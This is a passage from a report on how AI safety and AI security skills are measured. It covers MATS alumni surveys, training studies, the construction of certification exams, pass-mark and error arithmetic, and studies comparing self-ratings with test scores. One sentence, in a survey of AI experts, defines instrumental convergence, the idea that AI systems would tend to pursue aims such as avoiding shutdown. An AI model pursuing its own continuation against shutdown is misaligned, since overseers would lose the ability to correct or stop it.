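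#### What MATS alumni think helped them

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, asked MATS alumni what they thought had made the difference and received 123 responses. The most common single answer was increased research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24), a reference from the mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13). MATS's written summary of the survey ranks connections and the CV above skill, which is true only if the answers are grouped. The CV, connections and references together received 75 mentions.

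In a survey of MATS alumni, many thought the programme had made them better at research, and many thought it had made them easier to hire, which a prestigious programme could do without teaching them anything. The survey can't establish either effect, because alumni chose whether to respond and those whose careers went well are more likely to do so. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

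Publication rates are also hard to compare between cohorts, because later alumni had much less time to write a paper. Of the alumni whose last cohort was 6.1, 83% reported at least one paper since the programme, against 33% of those from cohort 8.1. The employer figures look wrong. The table puts 94% of cohort 8.1 respondents at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company, so either the categories overlap or the table contains an error.

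#### Comparing people who only just got in

The programmes could get better evidence of whether their training works with little extra effort. Most score their applications, keep applicants' contact details and reject many more people than they accept. Applicants just below the cutoff are probably about as able as those just above it, so a programme could compare what the two groups went on to do.

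Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores 70 or more. Eighteen months later, 12 of the 20 people who scored just above 70 work full time in AI safety, and so do 8 of the 20 who scored just below. The comparison suggests that only 20 percentage points of the 60% placement rate among those just above the cutoff are due to the programme. A more careful version, called regression discontinuity, plots outcomes against scores on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump at the cutoff.

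With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about -10 to +50 points, so the programme might have had no effect. The audit therefore recommends pooling several programmes' records. It also warns that applicants gave their details for a selection decision, so a programme would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification to use those details for research.

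MATS replied in the comments on the audit that it mainly aims to speed up the careers of strong people, and that an updated impact analysis was under way. It cited a survey in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS. MATS also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had studied the programme's impact in detail but hadn't published the results. When a commenter suggested admitting some of the best applicants at random, MATS objected that it couldn't justify giving its best mentors slightly weaker fellows because it expected human-level AI within a few years.

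That objection has some force against a randomised trial, but none against following up applicants who narrowly missed admission, because a follow-up doesn't change who gets in. If speed is the main aim, such a study could also compare how long each group took to start work in the field. The remaining difficulty, which MATS also raised, is that it cares most about lowering the risk of catastrophe from AI. Nobody can observe that directly in the short term, and measures such as jobs and papers might be misleading substitutes.

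### Training inside companies

Many practitioners learn on the job, and many more employees take a short course on responsible AI because their employer requires it. The easiest statistic for a company to report is the completion rate, the share of staff who finished. It doesn't measure even the first of Kirkpatrick's levels, which is whether participants found the course useful. If 98% of staff completed a module that let them click through the slides and retake the quiz until they passed, the figure mostly reflects how well the company reminded them to finish.

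Companies have had little legal reason to go further, because the EU's original AI literacy duty didn't require them to measure what staff knew. A company could publish the share of staff who answered unfamiliar questions correctly at the first attempt. To measure behaviour, it could check whether teams that had taken the course reported more problems with their systems than teams still waiting to take it.

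### Studies with a comparison group

Direct tests of AI safety courses are missing, but two studies of other groups measured both how people rated themselves and what they could do.

The first took place in a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they make mistakes, and how to check and improve a prompt or an answer. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Without telling the pupils, the researchers left important information out of half the prompts, so the chatbot was likely to give a vague or incomplete answer.

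Pupils who took the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, against 66.7% in the comparison group. After accepting one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9%. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. Pupils in the comparison group lost marks when they replaced a good suggested prompt with their own, but pupils from the workshop didn't, so the workshop seems to have taught them more than general suspicion.

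Before the science session, pupils completed one questionnaire on their attitudes to AI, including how reliable and useful they found it, and another on their general habits of monitoring their own thinking. Workshop pupils' answers about AI barely changed between the start of the workshop and the session. Neither questionnaire predicted final scores (r = .01 for the AI questionnaire and r = .04 for the other), but pupils' ability to tell complete prompts from incomplete ones did.

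The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may already have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been weaker or less interested than those who took it. The AI questionnaire also asked more about attitudes than about skill, and nobody had validated it for this age group. The study is therefore better evidence that a short workshop can change behaviour for a couple of days than that self-ratings of skill are worthless.

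The second study is closer to professional training, though it concerned evaluating government policies, not AI systems. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a five-day course that prepares UK civil servants to teach evaluation methods to colleagues. The Task Force, a government unit, ran both the course and the trial. It randomly gave 63 of 118 volunteers and nominees a place in July 2025 and put the other 55 on a waiting list. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained group was keener or more able to begin with.

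The course raised people's confidence in delivering training by about one point on a five-point scale, compared with the waiting list. It also added about eight people to their network of evaluation contacts. The trained group scored somewhat higher on average on a 27-question knowledge test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Evaluation Task Force explains that the participants already knew a good deal about evaluation, which left less room for improvement. The test conditions may also have hidden some learning, because the trained group answered in silence with an invigilator present, while the waiting-list group received the questions by email and could have looked things up.

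Confidence in teaching and knowledge of methods differ, so people could reasonably gain one without much of the other. But the course was meant to make them better teachers, and the trial didn't measure their teaching. Observers who didn't know who had taken the course could have scored a short lesson by each person in both groups. Without a measure like that, the Task Force can't tell whether the more confident civil servants had become better at teaching.

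## How written certification exams are built and what a pass shows

Certification bodies write questions, grade the answers and compare each score with a pass mark, rather than relying on people's own view of what they have learned. The weight an employer should give a pass depends on how the body chose the questions and where it set the pass mark.

ISC2, a nonprofit membership body for cybersecurity professionals, is building an exam for a new AI security certification. It is best known for the CISSP, a general certification for experienced security staff. ISC2 announced the AI security certification in July 2026, and on 26 October it set out the exam's six subject areas and began recruiting people for a pilot (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Its chief executive, Scott Beale, said the credential "doesn't even have a name yet". ISC2 intends it mainly for people who secure AI systems, so an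 employer would learn little about a safety researcher or an evaluator from a pass.

ISC2 already asks about AI in its existing exams. ISC2's chief operating officer, Casey Marks, said in Network World's *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* that practitioners now face risks that go beyond those exams, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). It is less clear whether this work amounts to a separate job. In August, the staff leading the project said in ISC2's *Advancing AI Security Together* (2026) that they were exploring whether the profession needed a specialised credential. By October, Beale estimated that the exam could open as early as January 2027.

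### Finding out what the job involves

ISC2 started building its AI security certification with a job task analysis, a study of what people in a job do and need to know. ISC2's *Members at the Center of Building Our AI Security Certification* (2026) sets out plans for workshops in Alexandria (Virginia), London and Singapore from August. Volunteers there would describe how they secure AI systems and agree on the tasks and skills the job requires. ISC2 also ran surveys, and 10,000 volunteers contributed. Respondents to such surveys typically rate how often they do each task and how important it is.

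Most of an exam's content validity comes from this step. Without it, the exam would cover whatever its authors happened to know or found easy to write questions about.

The surveys have weaknesses that more respondents wouldn't fix. Volunteers are probably keener on a new credential than other security staff, and more of them may work in large organisations that already use a lot of AI. The job also differs between employers. Beale said in Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026) that a bank and a hospital still describe these roles very differently, so an average of the two might fit neither. A survey can also identify common and important tasks, but not the tasks that good practitioners do better than poor ones. If nearly everyone reviews suppliers' contracts adequately, questions about contracts won't help an employer predict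 who will miss an attack.

### From the survey to a blueprint

The certifying body then turns the survey into a blueprint, a plan that sets how many questions each subject gets. Suppose an exam has 50 questions and covers three tasks, and respondents gave each task two ratings from 1 to 5, one of them for importance. The body could divide the questions in proportion to the product of the two ratings, or to importance alone.

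| Task | How often | How important | Questions, both ratings | Questions, importance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review an AI supplier's security | 4 | 3 | 24 | 12 |
| Test a chatbot for prompt injection | 2 | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| Respond when an AI agent leaks customer data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 21 |

The two rules produce quite different exams from the same survey answers. People who are good at supplier reviews would do better on one, and people who are good in an emergency would do better on the other. Either rule is defensible, but an employer who mainly needs someone to handle incidents should know which one the certification body used.

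ISC2's six domains are AI concepts and security fundamentals; governance, ethics, risk and compliance; data management, privacy and model security; secure architecture, engineering and access management; secure operations and incident response; and threats, testing and lifecycle management. Testing shares a domain with two other subjects, which suggests that someone could pass with little skill at attacking a model. How likely that is depends on how much each domain counts toward the score.

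ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security managers, divides the questions on its Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) exam among governance (31%), risk management (31%) and technology (38%). It also lists 22 supporting tasks, including designing and implementing a security architecture for AI. The exam is entirely multiple choice, so it can test whether candidates recognise a good architecture but not whether they can produce one.

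### Writing the questions

Volunteers also write ISC2's questions and review each other's. Reviewers try to catch questions with two defensible answers, questions that depend on one company's product, and wrong options that nobody would choose.

Multiple-choice exams are often criticised for rewarding memorisation, which question writers can partly avoid by describing a situation and asking what to do. The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), for its AI governance exam, includes a question that asks which three of five metrics a company should track once a model is in use. Candidates get no credit for getting only two right. There are ten ways to pick three options from five, so someone who guesses has a 10% chance of answering correctly, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options.

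A correct answer to that question is decent evidence that the candidate knows what to monitor, and weaker evidence that they would notice a worrying trend in real data. Time also limits what questions can cover. Candidates for the IAPP's exam have about 100 seconds per question, which is enough to read a short scenario but not the record of an agent's work.

### What a pilot can find

ISC2 wanted 3,000 volunteers to take a pilot version of the exam in December 2026, and they had until 4 November to sign up. Marks said the pilot would provide "critical evidence" on whether the exam measures AI security competence reliably, fairly and defensibly.

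A pilot helps analysts find bad questions. Suppose they compare the 1,000 people with the highest total scores with the 1,000 who have the lowest. On one question, 850 of the top group and 400 of the bottom group choose the right answer, so the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. On another, 450 of the top group and 600 of the bottom group are right. The marking key may be wrong, or the strongest candidates may have noticed an exception that the author missed. The analysts should remove or rewrite this question. They can also use the pilot to estimate the exam's reliability and check whether a question is harder for people from one country than for equally able people from another.

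None of this can show that the exam measures competence, because an exam can be reliable and still cover the wrong things. To check that, ISC2 would need a measure from outside the exam, such as supervisors' ratings of the volunteers' work or scores on a practical task.

The pilot is probably ISC2's best opportunity to collect that evidence. People who do badly on a pilot still have their jobs, so their supervisors can rate them too, which avoids much of the range restriction that would weaken a study after launch. Even a small study would help. With 300 volunteers and a correlation of 0.30 between exam scores and work ratings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.40. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful exam from a useless one, provided the ratings are good.

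The schedule makes a study like this less likely. Opening the exam in January would leave a few weeks to analyse the pilot, replace bad questions and set the pass mark. ISC2 has said the launch depends on a successful pilot, but hasn't defined success in its announcements. The decision would be easier to trust if ISC2 had published in advance what result would make it delay the launch.

### Setting the pass mark

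Most certifying bodies set the passing score by trying to estimate what a barely competent practitioner would get. If they passed a fixed share of candidates instead, a person's result would depend on who else took the exam.

The standard way to set a pass mark is the Angoff method, which William Angoff introduced in 1971, according to the College Board's *Setting Standards*. A panel of experts first agrees on what a barely competent practitioner knows and can do. Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes the American Board of Radiology's panellists as volunteers who hold the certification themselves. Each panellist then estimates, for every question, how many out of 100 barely competent practitioners would answer correctly. The panel averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages.

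Here are three judges and five questions from an imaginary AI security exam.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a prompt injection attack | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Choose a defence against data poisoning | 70 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Choose the first step after an agent leaks data | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Decide who should approve a new AI supplier | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
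| Spot an attempt to copy a model from its query logs | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 |

The averages add up to 320, so the panel expects a barely competent person to get 3.2 of the five questions right, or 64%. On a 100-question exam with the same mix of difficulty, the pass mark would be 64. Judge A's estimates alone would set it at 70, and Judge B's at 60. A candidate with 66 right answers would therefore pass under the panel's mark but fail under Judge A's.

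The judges disagree because they are imagining different barely competent people. Judge A may work at a company where even junior staff deal with prompt injection every week. Exam bodies handle this by using more judges, letting them discuss their estimates and showing them pilot results. If a judge expected 90% of barely competent people to answer a question correctly and only 55% of all pilot candidates did, the judge should probably reconsider. In a new field, though, experts may disagree because nobody knows yet what a competent person should be able to do, and averaging their estimates would hide that problem.

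ISC2's process for its existing exams is similar, although ISC2 doesn't name the method. A panel from different regions and work settings discusses the minimum level of competence, with guidance from a psychometrician (a specialist in the statistics of testing), and rates each question's difficulty. A committee of board members sets the final pass mark. ISC2 then converts the number of right answers to a scale from 0 to 1,000, where the pass mark is always 700. This keeps results comparable when one version of the exam is slightly harder than another.

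Scaled scores are easy to misread, because a score of 700 doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were right. The IAPP (2025) candidate handbook gives a fictional example in which 50 right answers out of 75 become a score of 300 on a scale from 100 to 500. Each further right answer adds eight points.

ISC2 also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Suppose its new exam follows this rule and has ten questions on each of the six domains, with a pass mark of 39 out of 60. Someone who gets eight right in each of five domains and two right in the sixth (threats, testing and lifecycle management) scores 42 and passes, although guessing among four options would average 2.5 right in that sixth domain. The rule makes sense if employers want good all-round knowledge, but a pass isn't evidence of competence in each domain. The IAPP has no minimum for individual sections either.

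### How often the result is wrong

Even a well-chosen pass mark will misclassify some people, because exam scores depend partly on luck. A candidate might get several questions on a subject they studied the night before, or misread one that they could normally answer. Psychometricians call the average score that someone would get over many versions of an exam their true score. The standard error of measurement is roughly how far a single score typically falls from it:

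standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard deviation measures how widely candidates' scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points and the exam's reliability is 0.90, the standard error is 10 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 3.2 points.

A candidate whose true score is 2 points above the pass mark will fail if chance error lowers their score by more than 2 points, or 0.63 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens about 26% of the time. A candidate whose true score is 2 points below the mark has the same chance of passing. At 5 points above or below the mark, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 6%.

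Most candidates aren't close to the pass mark, so the overall error rate is lower. If the pass mark is at the average score, about 10% of candidates get the wrong result, and half of those should have failed. With a reliability of 0.80, the figure is about 15%. These figures include only errors in measuring what the exam covers. If the exam covers the wrong things, more of the decisions will be wrong for the job.

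An exam body could protect employers by raising the pass mark by one standard error. The candidate 2 points below the original mark would then pass only 5% of the time, but the candidate 2 points above it would fail about 64% of the time. This might be justified for someone who will approve medical AI systems alone, but it would be harsh for a junior analyst whose work others check.

Retakes make it more likely that a candidate whose knowledge falls short of the pass mark will pass. The Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) exam, from the Cloud Security Alliance and Northeastern University, has 60 questions and a pass mark of 80%, or 48 right answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate* lists two attempts as part of the price. If the exam draws its questions at random from a large pool, a candidate who can answer 75% of that pool correctly has about a 23% chance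 of passing on a single attempt. With two attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 41%, even if the candidate learns nothing in between. Banning retakes would be unfair to people who failed through bad luck, but an employer could reasonably ask how many attempts someone needed.

A reliability figure also depends on who sat the exam. If the standard error stays at 3.2 points but the standard deviation of candidates' scores is only 7 points, reliability falls from 0.90 to about 0.80. A pilot with many beginners as well as experts will therefore produce a higher figure than the same exam given only to experienced staff. The standard error near the pass mark is more useful to an employer, because it applies to the candidates whose results are in doubt.

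### What the experience rule adds

To earn ISC2's new certification, candidates will need four years of paid, full-time experience in cybersecurity or AI in addition to passing the exam. At least two of those years must be in cybersecurity, and at least one must be in two or more of the exam's domains.

The experience requirement provides some evidence that the exam can't, since employers have paid the candidate to do related work for years and would presumably have noticed very poor work. But it measures time, not quality. Holders of the CISSP and five other ISC2 credentials are exempt from the whole requirement. CISSP holders normally have five years of security experience, but it needn't involve AI, so someone who spent those years securing office networks could earn the AI security certification by studying for one exam. ISC2 could close this gap by exempting CISSP holders only from the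 cybersecurity part of the requirement.

### The credentials already on sale

The table compares four AI credentials that people can already earn, so employers don't have to wait for ISC2. The IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) is for people who manage AI risks and compliance. AAISM is for security managers. SecAI+, which the IT trade association CompTIA launched in February 2026, is for hands-on security staff. TAISE is for a broader group that includes people who lead their organisation's adoption of AI.

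Most of the details come from the issuers, including IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, ISACA's *AAISM Brochure 2025* (2025) and ISACA's *How to get AAISM certified*. The renewal period for AAISM comes from *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET OnLine. The renewal rules and exam locations for SecAI+ come from two training companies' materials, Fast Lane's *CompTIA SecAI+ (SECAI)* and ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*. "Not stated" means that the issuer's main exam page doesn't give that detail.

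| Credential | Exam | Prerequisites | Renewal | Supervision | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP AIGP | 100 multiple-choice questions, 2 hours 45 minutes | None listed in the candidate handbook | Continuing education, plus $250 a term or IAPP membership | Test centre, or online with a remote proctor | Not accredited by ANAB |
| ISACA AAISM | 90 multiple-choice questions, 2 hours 30 minutes | Active CISM or CISSP (both general security certifications) | Every three years, with 10 hours of AI education a year | Test centre, or online with a remote proctor | Not stated |
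| CompTIA SecAI+ | Up to 60 questions, some practical, 60 minutes | None; CompTIA recommends 3–4 years in IT, including about 2 in security | Every three years, by continuing education or an exam | Test centre, or online with a remote proctor | ISO 17024, according to CompTIA |
| TAISE | 60 multiple-choice questions, 2 hours | None, but the exam comes only with the course | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

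TAISE is a training certificate, although the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) called it a "certification program" in a press release. The exam is available only with the ten-module course, and the two together cost $795. It isn't clear from the course page how the issuers set the 80% pass mark, which could be a low standard if the questions are easy.

Three of the exams can be taken at home, and AI tools make supervision there more important. The IAPP acknowledges that home testing is inherently less secure. Its candidates who test at home photograph their surroundings and stay in view of a webcam, but the remote proctor can't see their screens.

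Renewal mostly depends on hours of further education, and the IAPP relies on holders to report most of these hours themselves. A practitioner who passed in 2026 could therefore hold the credential for years without answering another exam question. The IAPP replaces about 10–15% of the exam content each year, so roughly a third would be new after three years. The 2026 pass would still be evidence that the person once knew the basics, but not that they had kept up.

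CompTIA's claim of accreditation needs checking because it appears in an exam objectives document that CompTIA issued before the exam launched. An accreditor can hardly have examined how an exam runs before anyone has taken it. Employers can look the credential up in the directory of ANAB, the US accreditation board. Accreditation applies to individual credentials, so although ISC2's *Certification Exam Outline* notes that ANAB accredits the CISSP, this wouldn't automatically cover ISC2's new exam.

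At least one AI credential has ANAB accreditation. TRECCERT, a private certification body, announced the accreditation for its certifications in implementing and auditing ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. TRECCERT describes these as the first accredited personal certifications for that standard. They concern an organisation's policies and procedures, so they aren't evidence that the holder can test a model.

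Neither the IAPP's candidate handbook nor ISC2's explanation of its scoring includes a reliability figure, though both explain how the organisation sets a pass mark. Exam bodies often put such figures in separate technical reports. An employer who plans to require one of these credentials should ask the issuer for the standard error at the pass mark, the pass rate, and any study comparing the work of people who passed and people who failed. Such a study is the most important of the three and the hardest to do, but an issuer without one could still provide the two figures quickly.

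### A minimum standard or a promise of performance

An issuer could reply that employers ask too much of an exam if they blame it when a certified person turns out to be mediocre. On this view, a certification sets a minimum and doesn't rank the people above it or forecast how well each will perform. ISC2's scoring rules fit this, since its panels define the minimum level of competence and ISC2 doesn't tell candidates who pass how many questions they got right. In its *AIGP Candidate Handbook*, the IAPP also tells candidates that they can pass without complete mastery.

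An exam that only sets a minimum standard can't reasonably be expected to predict who will be the best auditor. Its issuer still needs evidence about how candidates perform at work, because setting a minimum implies that people below it would do the job worse. If people just below the pass mark do the job as well as people just above it, the exam excludes people for no benefit. An issuer could test this by following candidates on both sides of the mark, which is easier than ranking everyone.

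The issuers' marketing also promises more than minimum competence. According to the IAPP's handbook, the AIGP demonstrates that its holder "can ensure safety and trust" in AI development, which is a strong claim to base on 85 scored multiple-choice questions. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026), Marks said the new certification would give organisations greater confidence in their teams' ability to protect their operations. ISACA presents its exam as a test of "knowledge and ability", and the Cloud Security Alliance awards the title "expert" for a course and exam with no prerequisites.

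Some of these claims might be true, since people who pass a demanding exam probably know more about AI security than people who fail it, and that knowledge probably helps them do the work. But issuers can't defend their exams as a check on minimum knowledge and also sell them as proof of ability without evidence of it.

Practical exams would make the stronger claims more plausible. CompTIA includes some performance-based questions, but they can't be long, because the exam has up to 60 questions in 60 minutes. GIAC, a certification body linked to the SANS training company, uses hands-on questions in several AI security exams, according to *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role* (Korinchak, 2026).

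Certificate holders have to judge much of their competence themselves. Under the IAPP's code of conduct, they agree to take on only work that they can reasonably expect to complete with the necessary skills. If a hospital asks a newly certified AI governance professional to assess a diagnostic system, the professional has to estimate their own skill to decide whether they are ready, because their exam result can't settle that.

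## Self-ratings compared with test scores

Employers and professional bodies often ask people to rate their own AI skills. These ratings would be good evidence of competence if skilled people reliably rated themselves higher than unskilled people. Researchers have checked this by asking people to both rate themselves and take a test. So far, they have mostly studied members of the public and teachers.

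### What workforce surveys can show

ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields. It found that 41% were confident in their own ability to detect misinformation made with AI, up from 30% in 2025. Slightly fewer (36%) were confident in their organisations.

The rise could mean that people got better at detecting fakes, have better software, or have seen so much AI output that it no longer worries them. The two polls might also have reached different people. ISACA could have narrowed this down by showing respondents ten genuine items and ten fakes, but it mentions no test in its announcement.

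Other surveys have the same limitation. ISACA's *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed* reports that 84% of respondents to the 2025 poll considered themselves beginners or intermediates in AI. An auditor who works with machine learning researchers may answer "beginner" and know more than an auditor elsewhere who answers "intermediate". In a different ISACA poll, only 11% of European respondents felt "fully ready" for the EU AI Act, which could reflect poor preparation or a good understanding of how much the Act requires.

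Some surveys ask about other people's skills. In IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), 23.5% of respondents said that finding qualified AI professionals was part of the challenge. In a survey on privacy work by ISACA (2026), 53% believed today's privacy professionals had skills gaps. These answers usefully show training providers where employers see a need, but ISACA and the IAPP also sell training and credentials to meet that need. ISACA's announcement of its 2026 AI poll ends by promoting its three new AI credentials.

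In 2025 the researcher Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 21% said they had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. A "no" is fairly good evidence that someone doesn't understand the concept, since few people deny having heard of something they understand well, but someone who answers "yes" may recognise the phrase without being able to explain it. Survey designers can catch some false claims by adding an invented term to the survey and counting how many people say they know it.

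### Studies that gave people both measures

AI literacy researchers have mostly relied on self-ratings. Verí notes that 13 of the 16 AI literacy scales in a 2024 review were self-report questionnaires.

Several of the studies that also include a test use one of these questionnaires, the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS). In its short version (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, 2024), people rate themselves from 0 to 10 on ten statements, such as "I can assess what advantages and disadvantages the use of an artificial intelligence entails".

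In Koch and colleagues' *Meta AI literacy scale* (2024), 120 German-speaking adults, nearly all of them employed, completed the full questionnaire and a 30-question test of AI knowledge. Their overall self-ratings correlated with their test scores at .21. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .03 to .37, so the true correlation could be almost nil or moderate.

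Participants' self-ratings correlated more closely with how often they said they used AI (.49) than with what they knew about it. Self-rated understanding of AI correlated .25 with test scores, and self-rated ability to create AI correlated .02. The best predictor of test scores was a set of questions about handling one's own emotions (.41). The researchers suggest that people who manage their emotions well find it easier to learn. They may be right, but they calculated a dozen correlations with the test and hadn't expected this one, so the result may be partly due to chance.

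In another part of the project, 149 English-speaking adults completed MAILS and three other self-report questionnaires about AI skills. MAILS scores correlated at .85 with the overall score on one of the others. This agreement may only show that people describe themselves consistently, since people who feel confident about AI will say so on every form. A similar figure therefore may not show that an organisation's readiness questionnaire is valid.

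In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) gave the short MAILS to the 514 adults who took the AICOS test, and found the correlation of .04 between self-ratings and test scores mentioned earlier. Participants rated themselves just after answering 107 AI questions, which typically took about an hour, yet those who had done well rated themselves barely higher than those who had done badly. The test scores correlated more strongly (.42) with a short quiz on technical topics, mostly computing.

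These two studies share two authors, but the teams wanted opposite results. Koch and colleagues were validating the questionnaire, so they counted a positive correlation with a knowledge test in its favour. Markus and colleagues were validating the test and wanted to show that it measured something different from self-perception, so they counted a correlation below .20 in its favour. Both teams concluded that their results supported their own instrument. The correlations are still informative, but readers should be wary when a developer says such a result "supports validity" without saying what result would have counted against it.

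The same group later gave a 12-question version of the test to a larger sample of 2,131 German-speaking adults. According to Verí, scores on this version had a correlation of .05 with scores on the short MAILS.

### Matching the questions

A low correlation in these studies might be weak evidence of how well people judge their own knowledge, because MAILS includes questions about emotions and resisting persuasion, while the tests cover facts and concepts.

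Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, dealt with much of this problem by basing a questionnaire and a test on the same framework. They analysed results from 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The test questions described classroom situations. In one, teachers had to choose which task suited a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its answers more varied.

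The researchers grouped the self-ratings into four topics and the test questions into three, which gives twelve correlations.

| Self-rating | Test: understanding concepts | Test: evaluating AI's capabilities | Test: practical and ethical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding concepts | .24 | .14 | .14 |
| Using AI | .18 | .10 | .10 |
| Evaluating AI | .17 | .10 | .07 |
| AI ethics | .23 | .17 | .11 |

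If teachers knew which topics they were best at, their self-ratings should correlate most strongly with their scores on the same topic, but mostly they don't. Scores on evaluating AI had a correlation of .10 with teachers' ratings of their ability to evaluate AI and .17 with their ratings on ethics. Differences this small could be chance, but there is no sign that the ratings reflected each teacher's strengths and weaknesses. At best, they contained a little information about general knowledge of AI.

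A manager planning training might ask a team to rate itself on red-teaming, statistics and report writing, then buy a course on the topic with the lowest average. If practitioners resemble these teachers, the manager could easily choose the wrong course.

#### Teachers who over- and underrated themselves

Zhang and colleagues also used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. It produced six groups:

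- 43 teachers rated themselves highly but had lower test scores.
- 59 rated themselves low although their test scores were near average.
- 40 had fairly high ratings and similarly high scores.
- 47 had strong scores and average ratings.
- 99, in two groups, were close to average on both.

About a third of the teachers (102 of 288) were therefore in groups that clearly over- or underrated themselves. A course could help each group differently, for instance by showing overconfident people their mistakes and giving underconfident people harder work. But the groups don't show that there are distinct types of people, because whenever two measures are only weakly related, some people will be high on one and low on the other. If scores were normally distributed and correlated at about .15, the average in this study, around 23% of people would have an above-average rating and a below-average test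 score.

"Overrated" here also means only that a teacher's self-rating was high compared with other teachers' self-ratings. A rating of 4 out of 5 for "I am skilled in using AI applications" has no equivalent test score. If every teacher overestimated their skill, this method would still class many of them as accurate.

The study is unclear about whether training helps. Among the 186 teachers who had previously learned about AI, the researchers found a group of 75 (40%) who mildly overrated themselves. They found no such group in a separate analysis of the 102 teachers without prior learning, although 30 of those teachers formed a group that was weak on both measures. Yet in their discussion the researchers associate prior learning with "more balanced self-assessment", which conflicts with their results on overrating. A short course might give people the vocabulary to feel competent before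 they are. To test that, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after a course.

### The pooled estimate

Verí combined the three studies that reported a correlation between an overall self-rating and an overall test score. The combined correlation was .055, with a 95% confidence interval from -.047 to .156.

The calculation is a weighted average in which larger studies count for more. Each study's weight is its number of participants minus three, and each correlation first goes through a small adjustment, which turns .21 into .213 and leaves the others almost unchanged:

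(117 × .213 + 511 × .040 + 2,128 × .050) ÷ 2,756 = .055

The study of 2,131 people supplies 77% of the weight, so its problems affect the whole estimate. One problem is that the original paper reports a correlation of .05 with a p-value of .11, but with 2,131 people the p-value should be about .02. (A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the true one were zero.) Only around 1,000 people may have completed both measures, which would give a p-value near .11. Even then, the weighted average would move only to about .06.

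A more serious weakness is that one research group produced all three studies, using versions of the same questionnaire with German-speaking adults. Independent teams using different questionnaires might have found something different. Verí also left some available studies out of the pool because he hadn't finished extracting their numbers.

The width of the interval depends on the method. Verí's main method accounts for the difficulty of estimating the variation between studies from only three. A simpler method gives .018 to .092, which excludes zero. The difference matters little to an employer, because a correlation of .09 is almost as useless as zero for choosing between candidates. The main uncertainty is whether the figure holds for other questionnaires and other kinds of people, which can't be settled by any interval calculated from these three studies.

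### What such correlations mean for hiring

In 2014 the psychologists Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 earlier meta-analyses of how well people judge their own abilities, in areas from sport to medicine. The average correlation between self-ratings and performance was .29.

If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, there is a simple formula for the chance that someone in the top half on one measure is also in the top half on the other:

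chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

For r = .58, arcsin(r) is 0.619 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.197, and adding 0.5 gives a chance of about 70%. The table also shows how well people score on the test when an employer with many applicants picks the 10% who rate themselves highest. An employer who picked at random would get people who averaged the 50th percentile.

| Correlation | Source | Chance that someone in the top half on one measure is in the top half on the other | Percentile of the average test score among the top tenth by self-rating |
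|---|---|---|---|
| .055 | Verí's pooled estimate | 52% | 54th |
| .21 | Koch and colleagues | 57% | 64th |
| .29 | Zell and Krizan's average across many abilities | 59% | 69th |
| .58 | AICOS and another objective AI test | 70% | 85th (if the employer picks by the other test) |

With a correlation of .055, choosing the most confident applicants is barely better than choosing at random. With a correlation of .29, self-ratings would be of some use to an employer who had no other information, if nobody had a reason to exaggerate. But applicants do have a reason to exaggerate, while the people in these studies gained nothing by rating themselves highly, so self-ratings in a real application would probably be less accurate than the table suggests.

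The bottom row shows that even two tests of the same subject disagree about many individuals. An employer who rejects everyone below the median on one AI test would reject many people who would score above the median on another. A second test is still a much better guide than a self-rating.

#### Could poor measurement explain the low figures?

Unreliable measures weaken correlations because their scores are partly due to chance. The highest correlation expected between two imperfect measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In Markus and colleagues' study, the reliabilities were .83 for the test and .77 for the questionnaire, so the highest expected correlation was √(.83 × .77), or about .80. Correcting for unreliability raises the observed correlation from .04 to only .05.

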